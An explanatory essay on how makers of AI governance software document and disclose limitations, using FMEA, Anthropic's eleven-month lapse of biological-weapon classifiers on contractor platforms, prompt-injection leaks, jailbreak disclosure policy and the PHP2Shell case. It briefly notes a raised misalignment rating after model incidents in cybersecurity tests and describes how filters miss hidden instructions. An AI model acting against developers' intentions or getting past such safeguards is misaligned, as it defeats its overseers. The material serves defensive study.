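Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard engineering method for working out what could go wrong before it does. The US military set it out in 1949, and carmakers later adopted it. A team goes through a system part by part, listing the ways each part could fail, the cause and effect of each failure, and whatever would prevent or reveal it. The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen) and detection. A higher detection score means the failure is harder to catch, so 1 means that somebody will almost certainly catch it before it does harm, and 10 means that almost certainly nobody will.

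One row for the example gateway could look like this.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | The gateway restarts after an upgrade |
| Failure mode | It loads no policy and allows every call |
| Cause | The upgrade moved the folder that holds the policy files |
| Effect | Refunds of any size reach the payment system without approval |
| Existing control | The finance team reviews large refunds once a week |
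| Severity | 8 |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detection | 7 |

In the traditional version of FMEA, the team multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number, here 8 × 4 × 7 = 224, and works on the highest numbers first. The row also helps to compare remedies. A warning on the dashboard would make the failure easier to notice. If that brought detection down to 3, the number would fall to 96. If the gateway refused to start without a policy, occurrence would fall to 1 and the number to 56. (The team would then need a new row for a gateway that won't start, which is a nuisance for customers but costs less than unlimited refunds.)

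The product looks more exact than it is because the scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A failure with an occurrence of 8 is more frequent than one with a 4, but not necessarily twice as frequent. If the team scores two more failures, an attacker stealing the gateway's password for the payment system (severity 10, occurrence 2, detection 7) might get a product of 140, while late notices to managers that make customers wait an extra day (severity 3, occurrence 8, detection 6) get 144. The late notices would then rank above the stolen password. But the team could have labelled the worst level of severity 15 instead of 10, because the labels only have to keep the levels in order. The stolen password would then score 210 and rank above the late notices, although neither failure has changed.

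For this reason, the handbook that American and German carmakers' associations published jointly in 2019 replaced multiplication with a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores and gives severity the most weight. The maker of a governance product could use a simpler rule, such as dealing with every failure of severity 9 or 10 whatever its other scores. It could also publish the rows without the numbers. An operator can use the cause, effect and control, but the occurrence score for a new product is mostly a guess.

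Another weakness of FMEA that matters for safeguards is that its detection score assumes the control will still be working when the failure happens. Sometimes the same fault causes the failure and disables the control.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations in which a model might be helping somebody build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web, citing the August document, reported that from then until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic judged that many of these vendors could not have screened out the people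 the classifiers were meant to stop.

A setting intended only for internal use caused the failure by switching off the blocking. It also switched off the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". In an FMEA, a team that relied on the log to detect the failure might have scored it 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, a product of 60. With the logging off as well, the detection score should have been 10 and the product 200.

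Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could still have a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed during those months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts picked at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, in part because most of the conversations were short. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5, because staff read only 92 transcripts and would not have seen a dangerous one that the model failed to flag.

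The gap also led Anthropic to correct the rating in its previous Risk Report, issued in February 2026, from "very low" to "low". At the time of that report, the classifiers were still off on the contractor platforms, and the company had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. thezvi places this correction in the new document's part on chemical and biological weapons. In a separate change in the same document, Anthropic raised its current rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". That change got most of the press coverage, and Anthropic attributed it to incidents in cybersecurity tests.

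Anthropic concluded from the gap that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is the right inference, and few makers publish it. A safeguard that fails unnoticed for eleven months casts doubt on the company's other safeguards, because the same people and habits produced them. The August document describes several more process failures, though Anthropic redacted one incident in full.

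A commentary on the document, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), suggests two remedies that would suit governance software. Logging should be controlled separately from blocking, so that it continues whatever happens to the blocking. The maker should also regularly send inputs that the safeguard ought to catch, and treat the safeguard as broken if one gets through. For the example gateway, the maker could request a fake 5,000-dollar refund to a test account every hour and raise an alarm if the gateway doesn't refuse it. The tests have to cover every route. Anthropic's gap was confined to the contractor platforms, so a test conversation sent through the ordinary customer route would not have revealed it.

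### Writing the entry

Most entries on Microsoft's limitations page follow the same format. They describe what the toolkit does and doesn't do, then give an example gap (a short story of how the limitation could cause harm), the mitigations available today, the work Microsoft has planned and, where it applies, whoever outside Microsoft found the limitation. Some entries don't describe shortfalls. One explains that small projects don't need the whole toolkit, another that it works without Microsoft's cloud, which is a selling point, and a third is the "Is / Is Not" table. The entry on speed is more useful because it explains that the toolkit's published figure of under 0.1 milliseconds is for checking an action against the policy. Microsoft expects each exchange of messages between agents on different machines to take 5 to 50 milliseconds.

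The example gaps are the best part of the format, because an operator can compare them with its own agents. The mitigations need a more critical reading, as three of the entries show.

The first entry covers permitted actions that do harm in combination, as in the leak of the customer list through Slack. Microsoft suggests four mitigations: searching outgoing content for patterns that look like personal data, testing how well prompts resist injection, adding a separate safety filter for the model, and limiting the number of tool calls. The pattern search would probably catch a list of e-mail addresses, but it would do less well with a message saying that the company's three largest customers are behind on their payments, because that message contains no pattern to match. The limit on tool calls helps against long chains of actions, but this leak takes only two calls. An operator who cannot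 accept the risk would do better to stop any agent that reads customer data from posting in public channels.

The second entry is that the audit log records attempts, not outcomes. In Microsoft's example, an agent calls a web service that reports success but returns out-of-date information, and the log shows that the action was allowed and executed. The same could happen with the furniture retailer's 450-dollar refund. The payment system accepts the request, the bank rejects the transfer an hour later because the customer has closed the account, and the gateway's log still shows an approved refund. Microsoft advises operators to track success rates, prepare steps that undo a failed series of actions, and check results in their own code. It plans to let operators attach checks that run after an action, and to mark each logged action as succeeded, failed or unknown. The "unknown" label is sensible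 because many systems confirm only that they have received a request, so having to choose between "succeeded" and "failed" would force a guess.

The third of these entries, number nine on the page, is the missing-policy problem that Periculo found. It also describes a second way for agents to run unchecked while the dashboard looks reassuring: a permissive mode that allows every action, which a developer might use without realising what it does. Microsoft plans a warning at startup when no policies are loaded, and a dashboard that shows whether the toolkit is enforcing rules, not just whether it is installed. In the FMEA row above, both measures would improve the detection score but not change the occurrence score. The toolkit's strict mode would reduce occurrence, but the operator has to turn it on.

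Microsoft's entries lack some details that smaller projects include. ACGP's *Known Limitations* applies to one version of the protocol, 1.0 Alpha, and gives the impact and a mitigation for each entry. tafreeman's *KNOWN LIMITATIONS*, for a tool that runs agent workflows, adds a status, such as "Accepted for v0.3.0", which shows that the maintainer knows about the problem and has decided to release anyway. Microsoft's entries have no severity rating, and for most of them a reader cannot tell which versions are affected.

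With these parts added, the gateway's entry on repeated refunds could read as follows.

| Part | Entry L-07 |
|---|---|
| Limitation | The gateway checks each refund separately and does not add up refunds to the same customer |
| Versions | All versions up to and including 2.3 |
| Example gap | An agent pays one customer five refunds of 190 dollars, and no manager sees any of them |
| Seriousness | Moderate; losses continue until somebody reviews the payments |
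| What to do now | Set a daily limit per customer in the payment system |
| Planned work | Running totals for each customer, intended for version 2.5 |
| Found by | A customer's finance team, 3 March |
| Status | Open; last reproduced on version 2.3 on 20 March |

The most important line is "What to do now". It describes a control outside the gateway that an operator can set up the same day and that would work even if version 2.5 never came out.

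### Announcing a new flaw

After confirming and writing up a flaw, a maker has to decide when to publish it. In computer security, people who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix and then tell the public. This works less well for flaws that nobody knows how to fix. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore separates two kinds of flaw in version 1.0 of its policy, dated 27 August 2026.

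Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a security vulnerability must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, malicious actors must be able to exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific and feasible technical fix must exist. Ordinary software vulnerabilities usually qualify, as do the most severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards on almost any subject. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally discloses the vulnerability publicly within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix it.

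A behavioural flaw is a pattern in a model's behaviour that makes it less reliable or trustworthy, or harms its users. Examples include flattery, manipulation and poor responses to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing a flaw. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or only keep consumers from choosing a safer product.

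The definition of a security vulnerability requires that a fix be possible. Developers therefore have no general promise of advance notice about dangerous flaws that nobody can repair. For the worst cases, an exception lets Transluce withhold details if publishing them would foreseeably do more harm than good. Transluce may also hold back some attack examples to test later whether the developer has fixed the flaw or only blocked the published examples. Other exceptions cover confidentiality agreements, personal information, and developers who retaliate against researchers or offer them no legal protection.

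The gateway's maker could sort its own findings in much the same way. The used approval that worked a second time is a vulnerability with an obvious fix, and announcing it before the fix is ready would mostly help thieves. The maker should publish the entry on the five small refunds at once. Operators can protect themselves today with a daily limit, but only if they know about the problem, and a dishonest customer could discover it by asking for a second refund. For a finding between the two, the maker can ask whether an operator or an attacker could act on the information sooner.

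### Reducing and removing limitations

When a maker reduces a limitation, the document should still list it in a narrower form, but makers tend to put more effort into announcing features than into correcting the list of limitations. The toolkit's releases in the spring of 2026 show how that list can stop matching the announced features.

Microsoft planned to address harmful combinations partly by having agents declare what they intend to do. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, version 3.5.0 introduced this in early May as intent-based authorization. The agent declares its planned actions, a person or the system approves them, and the toolkit checks each action against the plan as it happens. Afterwards, the toolkit confirms that the agent did only what it had declared. Microsoft's *Tutorial 48* explains how to use the feature, and on 14 May Microsoft (2026) described it in a blog post as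 part of the product. On 18 May, the limitations page still listed it as something Microsoft was building.

An outdated limitation is less dangerous than an outdated guarantee, but an operator worried about leaks could still read the page and never learn that a partial remedy exists. The remedy is partial because an approver may accept a plan to read the customer list and post to Slack without seeing the danger. The operator can also choose a "soft" block, which lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert but lets the undeclared action proceed. A better entry would state that, since version 3.5.0, the limitation is smaller if the agent declares its plans and the operator has chosen to deny undeclared actions, and is otherwise unchanged.

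The opposite error, omitting a limitation that exists, is more serious. The toolkit has privilege rings, which are permission levels meant to restrict what an agent can do. In the notes for version 3.6.0, Microsoft announced that the rings, "previously stubs", now enforced real isolation. A stub is placeholder code that has a function's name but doesn't yet do its job. The limitations page had no entry about this. It described the rings as working and even recommended them for isolating commands to physical machinery. Operators could therefore learn about the limitation only from the announcement of the fix, and anyone who had relied on the rings in an earlier version had less protection than the page suggested.

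A third entry shows why planned work needs a follow-up. The toolkit's Python and .NET libraries give agents identifiers with a different prefix from the one its TypeScript, Rust and Go libraries use. A rule written for one prefix doesn't match the other, so a rule that forbids an action to every agent with the Python and .NET prefix would miss a TypeScript agent. Microsoft planned to standardise the identifiers in version 4.0. That version came out on 1 June, and its release notes list many changes but not this one. An operator can't tell from the notes whether Microsoft postponed the change or made it and left it out of the notes.

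Closing an entry should take as much care as adding it. The gateway's maker would repeat the original five refunds on version 2.5 with default settings. If the gateway now stops the second one for approval, the maker can close the entry. The entry should stay on the page, marked "fixed in 2.5", because some customers will still be running version 2.3, which has the limitation.

### Keeping documents current

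Some products change without a release the operator would notice. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that check what users send to an AI model and what the model answers. The filters run on AI models. In *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS explains that it updates these models from time to time to deal with new attacks and add functions, and that the updates apply automatically. It advises customers to keep testing their filters.

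Automatic updates are good for security, since most customers would be slow to install them, but they can also make earlier measurements out of date. Suppose a customer finds in March that its filter misses 4 of 100 hidden instructions and reports this on its limitations page. After an update in April, the filter might miss 2, or it might miss 7 and also block some harmless messages it used to allow. The page would then be wrong even though the customer had changed nothing. The customer can address this by keeping the 100 test messages, rerunning them on a schedule and publishing the date of the last run beside the result.

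Dates and version numbers let a reader see that a document may be out of date. To see what has changed, the reader needs a change log, which lists the changes in each version, or a redline, which is a copy of the text with every deletion and addition marked. Anthropic (2026) provides all of these for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The policy's web page lists each version since September 2023 with the date it took effect. Recent minor versions come with a redline, and a dated note explains each change. In the note for version 3.1, for example, Anthropic says that readers had found a phrase about doubling the rate of AI progress ambiguous, and specifies which meaning it intended.

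A redline is harder to dispute than a change note, because the note is the maker's own description of the change. Anthropic's note for version 3.3, from May 2026, describes a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that would "better track the threat model of concern". The Next Web quoted the wording of what appears to be the same change. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which is harder to meet. Anthropic may well have good reasons for the change, but someone who read only the note would not know that the threshold had been raised.

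Small corrections can matter as much as new versions. A risk assessment that discusses the model Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 7 April. Three days later, Anthropic added a change log at the front. One item clarifies that red-teamers had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. Without the log, someone who read the document on 8 April would have kept believing that the test was broader than it was.

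Outside reviewers need to know which version of a text they reviewed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Because Anthropic was going to change that section, METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the text it first received and one that anticipated the changes, with an appendix on the differences. With a single review, readers might have mistaken METR's opinion of one version for its opinion of the other.

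Planned work also needs dates. Microsoft lists what it is building without saying when it expects to finish, so readers cannot tell whether an item is late. Anthropic (2026) logs its safety goals with target dates and records when it meets them. In October it reported completing a goal on internal red-teaming ahead of its 1 January 2027 target. As evidence, it reported that an automated system did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 matched tests against people who had entered its bug bounties, contests that pay for successful attacks.

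The toolkit's own change log was worse. In early June, Microsoft's *Changelog*, a page on the toolkit's documentation site, contained only the words "Documentation coming soon". The release notes linked to a fuller change log in the code repository, where developers would probably find it but a compliance officer might not. Microsoft published version 3.7.0 partly to add the missing documentation for 3.6.0, the version in which the privilege rings started to work.

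A maker can prevent much of this by tying the limitations page to the release process. Microsoft already keeps the page alongside the toolkit's code. It could also refuse to publish a version until somebody has read each entry and marked it as unchanged, reduced or fixed. Reviewing the twelve entries should take less than an hour.

### What the law requires

Two European Union laws require parts of this practice. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to give its deployers, the organisations that use the system, clear instructions that cover its "capabilities and limitations of performance". The instructions must include the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, circumstances that could reduce it, and foreseeable uses or misuses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where relevant, they must also explain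 how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

Governance software will often not be a high-risk AI system itself, but it may be part of one. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, and to describe its limitations, its provider would need to know those of the gateway that checks its actions. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of such components to provide the necessary information under a written agreement. It exempts most components released under a free and open-source licence, so a provider that uses one may have only the public limitations page to work from.

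The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 13 would start to apply to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Makers should take the date from the latest consolidated text of the Act, because summaries written before the proposal give only the original date.

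The Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly, because it covers most software sold in the EU, whether or not it contains AI. Annex II requires manufacturers to tell users, among other things, the product's intended purpose and security properties, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, the date when security support ends, and any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. The last item covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, so a manufacturer would probably have to disclose that its gateway allows everything when an operator forgets to load a policy.

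These duties to inform users apply from 11 December 2027. The Act's rules on reporting exploited vulnerabilities have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users. The Act does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a volunteer project can publish a gateway without a limitations page.

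## When publishing security detail helps attackers

The Cyber Resilience Act will probably require makers to warn operators about missing policies, but such a warning also helps attackers. People in computer security argued about this problem long before AI, and they gave makers two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. One is that publishing a full description of a secure system does not put it at risk. The other is that defenders should tell attackers as little as possible.

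### What open design covers

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key, a short secret that the users share and can change, has to stay hidden. Armies need this because too many people use a cipher for it to stay secret for long. Replacing a captured system is also slow, while officers can change a captured key in a day.

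*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) applied the idea to computers and included "open design" among its eight design principles. Under this principle, a protection mechanism should depend on the secrecy of keys or passwords rather than of its design, because keys and passwords are easier to protect. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check it before relying on it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

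In the example gateway, the mechanisms include the rule that a released refund must match the one the manager approved, and the hash chain that reveals changes to the log. The secrets are the password for the payment system, the key that signs the log and the managers' logins. Someone who knows exactly how the hash function works still can't change an approved refund from 450 dollars to 4,500. If a maker is afraid to describe a mechanism like this, buyers have reason to suspect it is weak.

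The principle of open design is narrower than the slogan "no security through obscurity". It concerns what security should depend on, and doesn't require a maker to publish everything except its passwords. Some details are neither mechanisms nor keys. For example, a fraud detector may hold refunds for review once they reach a certain total. Like a key, that exact number works better while it is secret. Unlike a key, it may be easy to find by trial and error, many of the maker's customers may share it, and nobody may think to change it after a leak. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether to publish it.

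### Swire's model

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a mailing list for security researchers, Swire (2004) contrasted the slogan with the military saying "loose lips sink ships" and asked how disclosure could both improve and harm security. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the paper he was announcing, gives his answer. Swire was a law professor who had advised the Clinton White House on privacy.

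The two sayings rest on different assumptions about who learns more from disclosure. Supporters of open-source software assume that attackers learn little they didn't already know, while designers and other defenders learn a lot. A general hiding an ambush assumes the reverse. Swire adds two other situations. In the first, disclosure helps both sides a great deal, as with warnings about a current attack, so defenders may want to share the information within a limited group. In the second, the information is already public, so disclosing it helps neither side much.

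In Swire's model, five factors determine how long secrecy stays useful: how well the defence stops a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, how freely they share what they learn, and how easily the defender can change the defence before the next attempt. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical" because it rates these factors as high or low without giving them numbers.

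A hidden tripwire may protect a warehouse well against a burglar who gets one try. But when software is sold to thousands of companies, an attacker can try again with almost no effort, learn from each refusal and post the results online, so hiding how the software works soon stops helping. Swire thinks secrecy helps the defender a great deal in surveillance, where a person who doesn't know about the watcher learns nothing by walking past.

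Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's conclusion that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. He asked Swire, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and then asked whether he would know if somebody had stolen his chair. This is a good objection, but it can support either secrecy or disclosure. A defender who hasn't noticed an attack can't change the defence before the next one, so what the attacker knows stays useful for longer. But the defender also needs outsiders to find weaknesses that no visible loss would reveal, and outsiders can do this better if they know how the product works.

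Byrden (2004) complained in another reply, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, that arguments about "disclosure" wrongly treat it as publishing every detail, which its supporters don't want. A maker can avoid that mistake by deciding separately whether to publish each detail.

### A rule for each detail

The maker should publish a detail if

*B* > *N* × Δ*p* × *L*.

*B* is the benefit to defenders, *N* is the number of attack attempts, Δ*p* is how much the detail raises each attempt's chance of success, and *L* is the loss from each successful attempt. (Swire uses *L* for attackers' learning.) All the figures cover the same period, such as a year. Δ*p* counts only what attackers gain beyond what they could have learned anyway, so it depends on Swire's conditions. If attackers can try often and share what they learn, they will soon have the detail without the maker's help,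 and Δ*p* is small.

Suppose 400 companies use the example gateway, and thieves try 2,000 times a year to get money through it. The maker is deciding whether to publish a warning about the missing policy, and whether to publish the exact totals at which a new fraud detector holds a customer's refunds. All the figures are invented.

| | Warning about the missing policy | Exact detection thresholds |
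|---|---|---|
| Benefit to defenders, *B* | $300,000 | $10,000 |
| Attempts, *N* | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Added chance of success, Δ*p* | 0.0005 | 0.03 |
| Loss per success, *L* | $5,000 | $900 |
| Added loss, *N* × Δ*p* × *L* | $5,000 | $54,000 |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold |

Without the warning, 20 of the 400 companies would run the gateway with no policy at some point in the year, and each would lose 20,000 dollars on average through fraud and agents' mistakes. The warning reduces the 20 to 5, which saves 300,000 dollars. Thieves also learn from it that a few gateways have no policy, but as long as outsiders can't tell which five, the warning can hardly help with more than 5 in every 400 attempts, or 1.25 percent. Even at that rate, the added loss would be 125,000 dollars, well below the 300,000 saved.

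Publishing the thresholds would help defenders much less, because operators can already see them in the gateway's settings. It would mainly save the maker from answering buyers' questions. A dishonest customer who knew the exact refund total that triggers the detector could stay just below it. The maker can still publish that the detector adds up refunds to each customer, and how well it did in tests, which is most of what a buyer needs to know. But if a dishonest customer could find the total with two or three small refunds, Δ*p* would be close to zero. Secrecy would then achieve little, and the maker would do better to let each operator set a different total.

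### How little anyone knows about Δ*p*

A maker can't measure Δ*p* from its incident reports, because it never sees what would have happened if it had made the other choice. It could instead run an experiment in which two groups of hired testers try to get a forbidden refund through a test gateway, and only one group has the draft document. Suppose 40 of 200 attempts succeed with the document and 34 of 200 without it. The difference is 3 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 to +11, so the experiment hasn't shown whether the document helps attackers. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take about 3,000 attempts in each group. Automated attackers could make that many, although their attempts might be too similar to count as separate evidence.

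It is often easier to work out how large Δ*p* would have to be to change the decision. For the warning, it would have to be 0.03, more than twice the plausible maximum of 0.0125, so the maker can publish the warning with some confidence. For the thresholds, it would have to be about 0.006. The experiment can't rule out values above or below that, so the decision to withhold the thresholds rests on judgement. The maker can still publish them later but can't take them back once they are out, which favours withholding them.

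That argument can justify withholding almost anything, and makers have other reasons to like it. A later paper by Swire, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates secrecy that protects a system from secrecy that helps a company beat its competitors. The second kind does not belong in the rule, and a maker should not count a lost sale as a loss. If a buyer reads about a limitation and chooses a safer product, that choice is part of *B*. A maker that withholds something for security should at least record the Δ*p* it assumed and why, so that others can challenge the figure.

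### Applying the rule to classes of information

Most details in a trust document fall into a few classes, and the maker can start with a default for each.

| Information | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | Publish | Buyers cannot judge the product without them, and they tell attackers little |
| Assumptions | Publish | Operators have to keep them true |
| Component names | Publish those that operators must update | Operators need to match them against security warnings |
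| Policy rules | Publish the rules that come with the product; leave operators' own rules to them | Everyone with a copy has the first kind, while the second may reveal a company's internal limits |
| Detection thresholds | Withhold exact values | They help someone stay just below them |
| Unfixed flaws | Publish a precaution; withhold technical detail until there is a fix | Operators need the precaution, and attackers need the detail |
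| Private test cases | Withhold | They lose value once models train on them |

Makers are probably most tempted to hide assumptions, because each one shows where the guarantee stops. A thief who reads "The agent has no other route to the payment system" will know to look for another route. But a competent thief would look anyway, and an engineer at the furniture retailer who hasn't read it could easily open such a route by accident.

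Whether to publish component names is harder to decide. If someone finds a serious flaw in a database that the gateway contains, operators need to know that they are running that database. But customers can't update a database that runs only on the maker's own servers, so publishing its exact version helps them little. Makers may not be free to choose, since certification schemes such as the Common Criteria and various laws set rules on what a public document can omit.

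How much to disclose about policy rules also depends on the reader. The retailer can tell customers that a manager reviews large refunds without telling them which account histories trigger an extra check. The default of withholding details about an unfixed flaw should change if attackers are already using it. Withholding them then mostly affects operators and researchers, who could use the details to look for signs of a break-in.

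### Learned filters and private tests

Open design works best when a designer can separate the mechanism from the secret. That isn't possible with a learned filter, such as a model that scans customers' e-mails for hidden instructions. The filter's decisions depend on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training, and there is no small, separate key among them. Keeping the weights private is still useful, because someone with a copy of the filter could test attacks on it without setting off an alarm. But if the weights leak, the maker can't replace them as it would a password. It has to train another filter, which will probably share many of the old one's blind spots if the training data is similar.

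Repairs to a filter are also less certain than repairs to code. If the gateway accepts the same approval twice, a developer can fix the flaw for every future refund. When a filter misses a hidden instruction, the maker can train it on that example, but the filter may still miss the same instruction in different words or start blocking harmless messages. A published example can therefore stay useful to attackers through several versions, which raises *N*. The maker should usually publish how often the filter fails and on what broad kinds of content, but keep the examples that got through private. For example, disclosing that the filter misses more hidden instructions in long attachments gives attackers a hint, but it also lets an operator respond by keeping long attachments away from the agent.

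Publishing private test cases can do harm even if no attacker reads them. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so published cases may end up in the training data. Suppose a new filter catches 98 of 100 published cases but only 91 of 100 fresh ones of the same kind. A buyer who saw only the first score would overestimate the filter by 7 points. The rule leaves out this harm, so the maker has to add it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of AI companies, partly because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. It says auditors should protect their criteria against gaming, for much the same reason that a maker should protect its test cases.

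### What studies of disclosure have found

Researchers have studied the effects of publication on attacks most closely for ordinary software flaws. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of the security company Symantec used records of files downloaded on 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. Attacks before publication lasted 312 days on average, and secrecy protected the attackers during that time. After publication, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That increase started from very few attacks, and it covers only flaws that somebody was already exploiting.

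A 2006 study by Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang used records of attacks on decoy computers and found that, on average, public flaws without a patch attracted fewer attacks than flaws with one. When a patch revealed a flaw that had been secret, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Attackers may have used the patch to find the flaw, since they can compare the old and new versions of a program.

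In 2010 Arora, Telang and two colleagues estimated that disclosure also made a software company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This effect belongs in *B*, but a maker doing the calculation for its own product will probably forget to include it.

None of these studies assigned flaws to publication or secrecy at random. People tend to publish a flaw when a patch is ready or attacks have begun, and either could change the number of attacks. The studies also count attacks, which may fail. They do, however, suggest a correction to the rule. If publication raises the number of attempts from *N*₀ to *N*₁ and the chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the added loss is

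(*N*₁*p*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀) × *L* = [*N*₀ × Δ*p* + (*N*₁ − *N*₀) × *p*₁] × *L*.

The first term is the original rule. The second is the harm from attracting more attackers, which can be large even if they learn nothing new from the document.

### AI and the PHP flaws

This happened on a very large scale in October 2026. About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its developers released fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody knew of a working attack, every possible fix had drawbacks, and work on one stalled repeatedly. The foundation called the delay a "structural failure".

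On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. Twelve days later one of its researchers reported a serious attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so their discoveries weren't fully independent. Still, within a month three teams reported a problem that had produced no known attack in two years.

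Secrecy is less valuable when attackers can find a flaw themselves. If they have a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, they have a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year. At 30 percent a month, the chance within a year is 99 percent. A maker that knows about an unfixed flaw should therefore treat secrecy as a short delay in which to fix the flaw.

AI can also turn a small hint into an attack more quickly, which is a reason for more secrecy in the days before a fix. Krazit (2026) reported in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved kept quiet for this reason. The secret got out shortly before the planned release, when the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online on 20 October. Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack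 working. Copies spread after Calif deleted it, and the foundation said that they "accelerated development" of attack code.

Early the next morning Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, released it to its users before the agreed time. This let attackers study the fix while everyone else was waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified the early release, but Barnes (2026) disputed those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Amazon later disclosed an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, so somebody probably knew about the flaws before the early release. Even so, the release benefited Chainguard's users while increasing the risk to other PHP users.

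Exploitation attempts rose quickly after the announcement. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, Poireault (2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions.

Very few PHP2Shell attacks seem to have succeeded. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. A day later, experts said in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) that most of the public attack code worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack, then retracted the report. In *PHP2Shell in the Wild*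 (2026), CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attack requests over five days. As of 26 October, it knew of no public attack code that worked reliably on PHP's default settings.

Skilled attackers had more success. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. Two days later, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that coordinated disclosure had largely worked, but that the internet had been lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

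The number of attempts was a poor guide to the danger, because *N* grew perhaps a thousandfold in hours while *p* stayed close to zero for most attackers. The common fear that anyone with an AI model could build a working attack from the patch within hours did not come true. But this case involved one pair of unusually difficult flaws, and nobody has established how much the attackers relied on AI. A flaw in a governance product may be much simpler. If a gateway fails to check one field, for example, comparing the old and new code could reveal the mistake almost immediately.

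Defenders used the early hints too. Poireault reports that French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could apply the fix. CrowdSec had a rule blocking the attack 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its patches. So even a leak can have some benefit, but it carries a high risk. The maker could provide most of that benefit by announcing when a fix will come and how to reduce exposure until then, without describing the flaw.

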